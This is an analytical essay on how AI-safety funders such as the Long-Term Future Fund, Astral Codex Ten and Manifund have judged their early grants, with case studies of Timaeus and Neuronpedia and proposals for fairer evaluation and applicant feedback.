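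Sempere found that grantees with experience in the work they proposed did significantly better. This is the review's most relevant finding for newcomers, but he gives no figures. He kept almost all his individual verdicts private, partly because a mistaken public one could badly hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, so outsiders can't check them. He also told a commenter that only one of the grants was for "upskilling", meaning paid time to learn, so the review offers very little evidence about a type of grant that the fund later made in large numbers.

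In 2023 the fund's managers said that upskilling grants had looked useful in quick internal checks, and that they were planning fuller evaluations with outside groups to reduce bias. It isn't clear that they published any before the fund closed. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, evaluated the fund that year and decided to rely on it. Its *Effective Altruism Funds* says this verdict doesn't carry over to the successor fund, which has new managers, and that the charity will probably evaluate that fund in early 2027.

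### Funders' accounts of their own grants

Astral Codex Ten published updates on 73 grants from two rounds, which cost about $3 million in total. Most of the evidence is self-reported, and at least 17 of the 73 grantees sent no new update. Two grantees had returned the money, one because the research was harder than expected. Scott Alexander commented on the projects but didn't define success, so the updates don't provide a success rate.

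One grant was meant to help Luca De Leo get started in AI safety research. He sent no update, but Alexander found that De Leo now runs the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. This might be a partial success for a funder who wanted another researcher, but a very good result for one who wanted more people in the field.

Alexander was disappointed that people with conventional credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. He also found that applicants who wrote impressively tended to be good bets, though this may be out of date because the first group applied in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. When he liked an idea but couldn't see how it would produce results, his doubt nearly always proved correct, and that lesson may last longer.

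He made a rough estimate of what the grants were worth. Start-ups that came out of the programme had a combined value of about $50 million, and a very early investor might own 5% of that, or $2.5 million. Only about a fifth of the grants went to start-ups, so he assumed that the charitable projects had done equally well and put their value at $10 million. He treats the result as a sanity check. It depends heavily on one successful company, and nobody has shown that the charitable projects did as well as the start-ups.

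At Manifund, Richardson praised three regrants and picked out three that seemed a poor fit for the programme. The poor fits were a grant for Epoch AI's confidential benchmark, $250,000 that a regrantor gave to his own organisation's magazine, and $100,000 for SaferAI, a group whose leaders seemed inexperienced for its rate of growth. The regrantor objected that the magazine had been out for only two weeks, and Manifund stressed that the money may have been well spent in all three cases. None of the three grants went to an unknown individual, so the review has no example of a failed first grant to a newcomer.

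In 2026, Manifund described seven early successes among its regrants. To choose them, it asked the AI model Claude to rank the regrants in hindsight, then used most of those at the top of the list. Manifund's regrantors had backed 201 projects by that summer, though many were too recent to judge.

Joel Becker, a regrantor, gave about $51,000 to eight projects. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, he stands by most of those decisions, citing as evidence that other regrantors deferred to his reasoning and that most of the projects later received significant money from others. He is more critical of his expectation that his large professional network would lead him to good applicants, since only one grant came from asking his contacts for recommendations.

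| Review | Who judged | Standard | Grants or projects | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sempere | An outsider using public information | Expectations at the time, as he understood them | 23 grants | 48% met or beat them |
| Astral Codex Ten | The funder, mostly from grantees' reports | None fixed | 73 grants | No success rate |
| Richardson | One Manifund employee | Fit with the regranting programme | 6 grants | 3 good fits, 3 poor |
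| Manifund | Manifund, with help from Claude | Later growth, influence and funding | 7 projects | All chosen as successes |
| Becker | The regrantor himself | Peers' opinions and later funding | 8 grants | Stands by most |

### Timaeus

Timaeus began as a six-month project on "developmental interpretability", which uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to study how sudden changes during training shape a neural network. In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues $143,200. Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland in the MATS programme, gave the most. The others were Ryan Kidd, Marcus Abramovitch and Rachel Weinberg.

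The regrantors had plenty of evidence about the team. It had published its plan and a detailed argument for why these sudden changes might matter. Its members had done machine-learning research and run a conference on the same theory earlier that year. Hubinger had also worked with Hoogland and knew how he approached research, which a stranger could not have learned from an application. Timaeus was a new organisation, but its main funder knew its leader much better than any funder would know the web developer with the lie-detecting probe.

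The regrantors couldn't have known whether the changes would appear where the theory predicted, or whether other funders would follow. Richardson, who admits to only a shallow understanding of the subject, thinks later papers have confirmed the main idea. Other funders soon followed. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) lists $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that autumn, then $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation that received $160 million.

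Manifund's claim of a 53-fold return comes from comparing that grant with the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, and crediting Timaeus with 20% of Resolution:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 160{,}000{,}000}{599{,}700} \approx 53$$

The 20% is a guess. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, and if the figure were 50%, the return would be 133-fold. If it were 10%, the return would be 27-fold and the regrantors' share would be worth $3.8 million, less than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting.

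Richardson also thinks Timaeus would probably have found its later funding without Manifund. If so, the regrantors saved Timaeus a few months and gave it some security. That could still be very valuable in a fast-moving field, but it is a much smaller achievement than creating a $160 million organisation.

### Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom

In July 2023 Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch funded two proposals through Manifund. Neuronpedia received $2,500, its first funding, for a game about the inner workings of language models. Joseph Bloom received $25,000 for six months of research.

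Neuronpedia succeeded after its creator dropped the proposed game and built open-source tools for studying models, which Manifund says DeepMind and Anthropic now use. Its later donors included the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Even a careful reviewer could not have predicted this from the plan for the game. A small working prototype might have shown that the applicant could build software people wanted to use, and the regrantors stood to lose only $2,500.

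Bloom was a safer choice because he had already spent six months doing independent research and had work that a regrantor could inspect. He used the grant to release SAE Lens, a software library for training sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. He also worked with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, and later became the model transparency lead at the UK AI Security Institute. In 2023 the regrantors could reasonably have forecast that he would finish something useful, but not that he would collaborate with Neuronpedia or that sparse autoencoders would become so popular.

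### A grant that disappointed

AI safety funders have published little about first grants that went badly. The most candid account of a disappointing grant comes from Astral Codex Ten and concerns a vaccine project. In 2021 Alexander funded RaDVaC, a group that designed open-source vaccines. He had the impression that it made a good COVID vaccine but couldn't overcome the regulatory, ethical and practical obstacles to using it, and that it mostly fizzled out as interest in COVID faded. When he wrote his review, its website mentioned nothing after 2022, although some members said they were still working on related projects.

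Alexander concluded that he should have been able to predict this, and that his theory of change had been too optimistic. He couldn't have known when he made the grant how quickly public interest would fade, but he could have asked who would approve the vaccine, who would make it and who would agree to take it. The probe proposal has a similar gap because it names no AI company willing to use the detector.

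### Why success stories are weak evidence

A funder can produce a list of impressive successes without being good at choosing. Suppose that 3.5% of the projects in Manifund's pool would have flourished whoever picked them. A funder that chose 201 of them at random would have backed about seven that flourished, as many as Manifund describes. To show that its regrantors have good judgement, Manifund would need evidence that they found more successes than a simpler method would have.

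Later funding is poor evidence for the same purpose, because the later funders weren't judging independently. Manifund says that early public comments by Hubinger and Kidd probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Hoogland agrees that having visible backers made a difference. Treating the later grant as confirmation therefore partly counts the regrantors' opinion twice. In the Dutch study by Bol and colleagues, an early-career grant brought narrow winners more money later but no measurable increase in publications or citations, so a funder that measured success by later money would have greatly overestimated what its grants achieved.

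Papers are an imperfect measure too. One of Alexander's grants paid for a survey on the ethics of deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, which was published in a journal. Alexander trusts the organisation behind the survey, so he assumes it will make such trials more likely, but he finds the effect hard to measure even after publication. An AI safety paper can be just as hard to judge. The web developer might publish a well-cited probe that no company uses, or a short report of a failed experiment that saves several teams from repeating it.

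Almost nobody tracks what happens to refused applicants, though a small example from Becker shows how easily a funder could. He passed over some projects he liked because he thought other grantmakers could assess them more easily, and he later noted that all of them had found funding. If he had also recorded what they produced, he would have had the start of a comparison group.

### What a fair test would need

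Before looking at any results, the funder would write down what counts as success. For small technical grants, success might mean that two years after the decision, the person has produced a piece of work that an outside researcher has used and that two expert readers think was worth at least its cost. The funder should also record harm, because counting only successes favours reckless projects.

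The readers shouldn't know who received a grant. An assistant could collect each person's work from those two years and remove acknowledgements of funders. Readers will still recognise some people and should say when they do.

The test also has to include refused applicants who scored close to the funding line. The application form could ask for permission to contact everyone after two years, and the funder could pay both groups $50 to reply. Without these steps, the replies could be very misleading. Suppose that 20 of 100 funded applicants and 20 of 100 refused ones succeed. All the funded applicants reply, because their contracts require it, but only 40 of the refused ones do, including 18 of the successes. The success rate among those who replied would be 20% for the funded group and 45% for the refused group, so the grants would seem to have done harm.

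Such a test needs more applicants than most small funders have. Suppose that 35% of funded applicants near the line succeed, against 20% of refused ones. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.35 \times 0.65 + 0.20 \times 0.80)}{(0.35 - 0.20)^2} \approx 135$$

Several funders would probably have to pool their results. A shared platform such as Lightcone Commons could make this easier, because it already holds applications from several of them. The funders would also need to record applicants' funding from other sources, since some refused applicants will have received grants elsewhere.

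Comparing applicants just above and below the funding line can show, at best, whether the money helped borderline applicants. It can't show whether managers were right to prefer some applicants to others. A simple way to test their judgement is to compare the refused applicants with each other, since none of them received the grant and it can't explain any difference in how they did later. If those who scored 2.4 did no better than those who scored 0, the scores probably contained little information about the applicants.

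Research on junior scientists shows why it matters to track every applicant. *Early-career setback and future career impact* reports that narrowly missing an NIH grant raised a junior scientist's chance of permanently leaving the agency's funding system by more than 10 percentage points. Yet those who stayed later outperformed the narrow winners, with papers that were more likely to be highly cited. This could be partly because weaker scientists left, although the researchers found that this didn't seem to explain the whole gap. An AI safety funder that looked only at refused applicants still working in the field could similarly conclude that its near misses had done far better than they had as a group.

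The results may not carry over to newcomers outside academia. The scientists in these studies had doctorates and usually a job, and they could apply again to the same large agency. A web developer who narrowly misses a $30,000 grant may stay in web development.

Independent comparisons of AI safety funders may become more common. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says the charity approached eight candidates for evaluation and would have liked to complete several reviews in this area in 2026. *What happened to impact markets* says Manifund wants to compare funders by the impact of their grants, and that its own small tests of paying for results afterwards "didn't pan out" because they were too complicated for the sums involved. Since Manifund is a funder, someone else should judge its grants.

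### What refused applicants hear

Funders often tell refused applicants very little. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives them no feedback, and other funders send a few general sentences. Sometimes an applicant hears nothing for months. In mid-2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money and paused about 40% of the grants that had passed its bar. One person who had applied at the end of April said they had emailed twice in four months without an answer, and a manager apologised. An automatic message saying "we like this but can't afford it yet" would have taken almost no effort and might have helped applicants decide whether to accept another job.

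Individual feedback takes more work. The fund refused 615 of the 878 applications it received in the year to March 2023. Spending 15 minutes explaining each refusal would take 154 hours. If a fifth of the applicants wrote back to argue, and each reply took another half hour, the total would rise to about 215 hours. Writing only to the 100 applicants closest to the funding line would take 25 hours, or 35 if a fifth of them argued.

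Those 100 letters might also do the most good. In the Dutch study, near-winners were 19 percentage points less likely than narrow winners to apply for the mid-career grant. If the letters closed half of that gap, about ten more of the 100 would apply again. About a quarter of the near-winners who applied won the grant, so two or three of the ten might win one. Nobody has tested whether a letter would have this effect, and a discouraging one could lead fewer people to apply.

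Feedback can also mislead applicants, because reviewers agree so little that someone could spend a month fixing one reviewer's complaint and then be assessed by another who liked the original version. Detailed comments on style or presentation would mostly help applicants write a more persuasive proposal without improving the project. A letter would be more useful if the reviewer explained how close the decision was, whether the main obstacle was money, the plan or a lack of evidence about the person, and which fault the applicant could check. The web developer might learn that the proposal came within half a point of the funding cutoff, that nobody had seen any of their machine-learning code, and that a probe trained on instructed lies may not detect spontaneous ones. A reviewer could write that in ten minutes, and the developer would know what to build before applying again.
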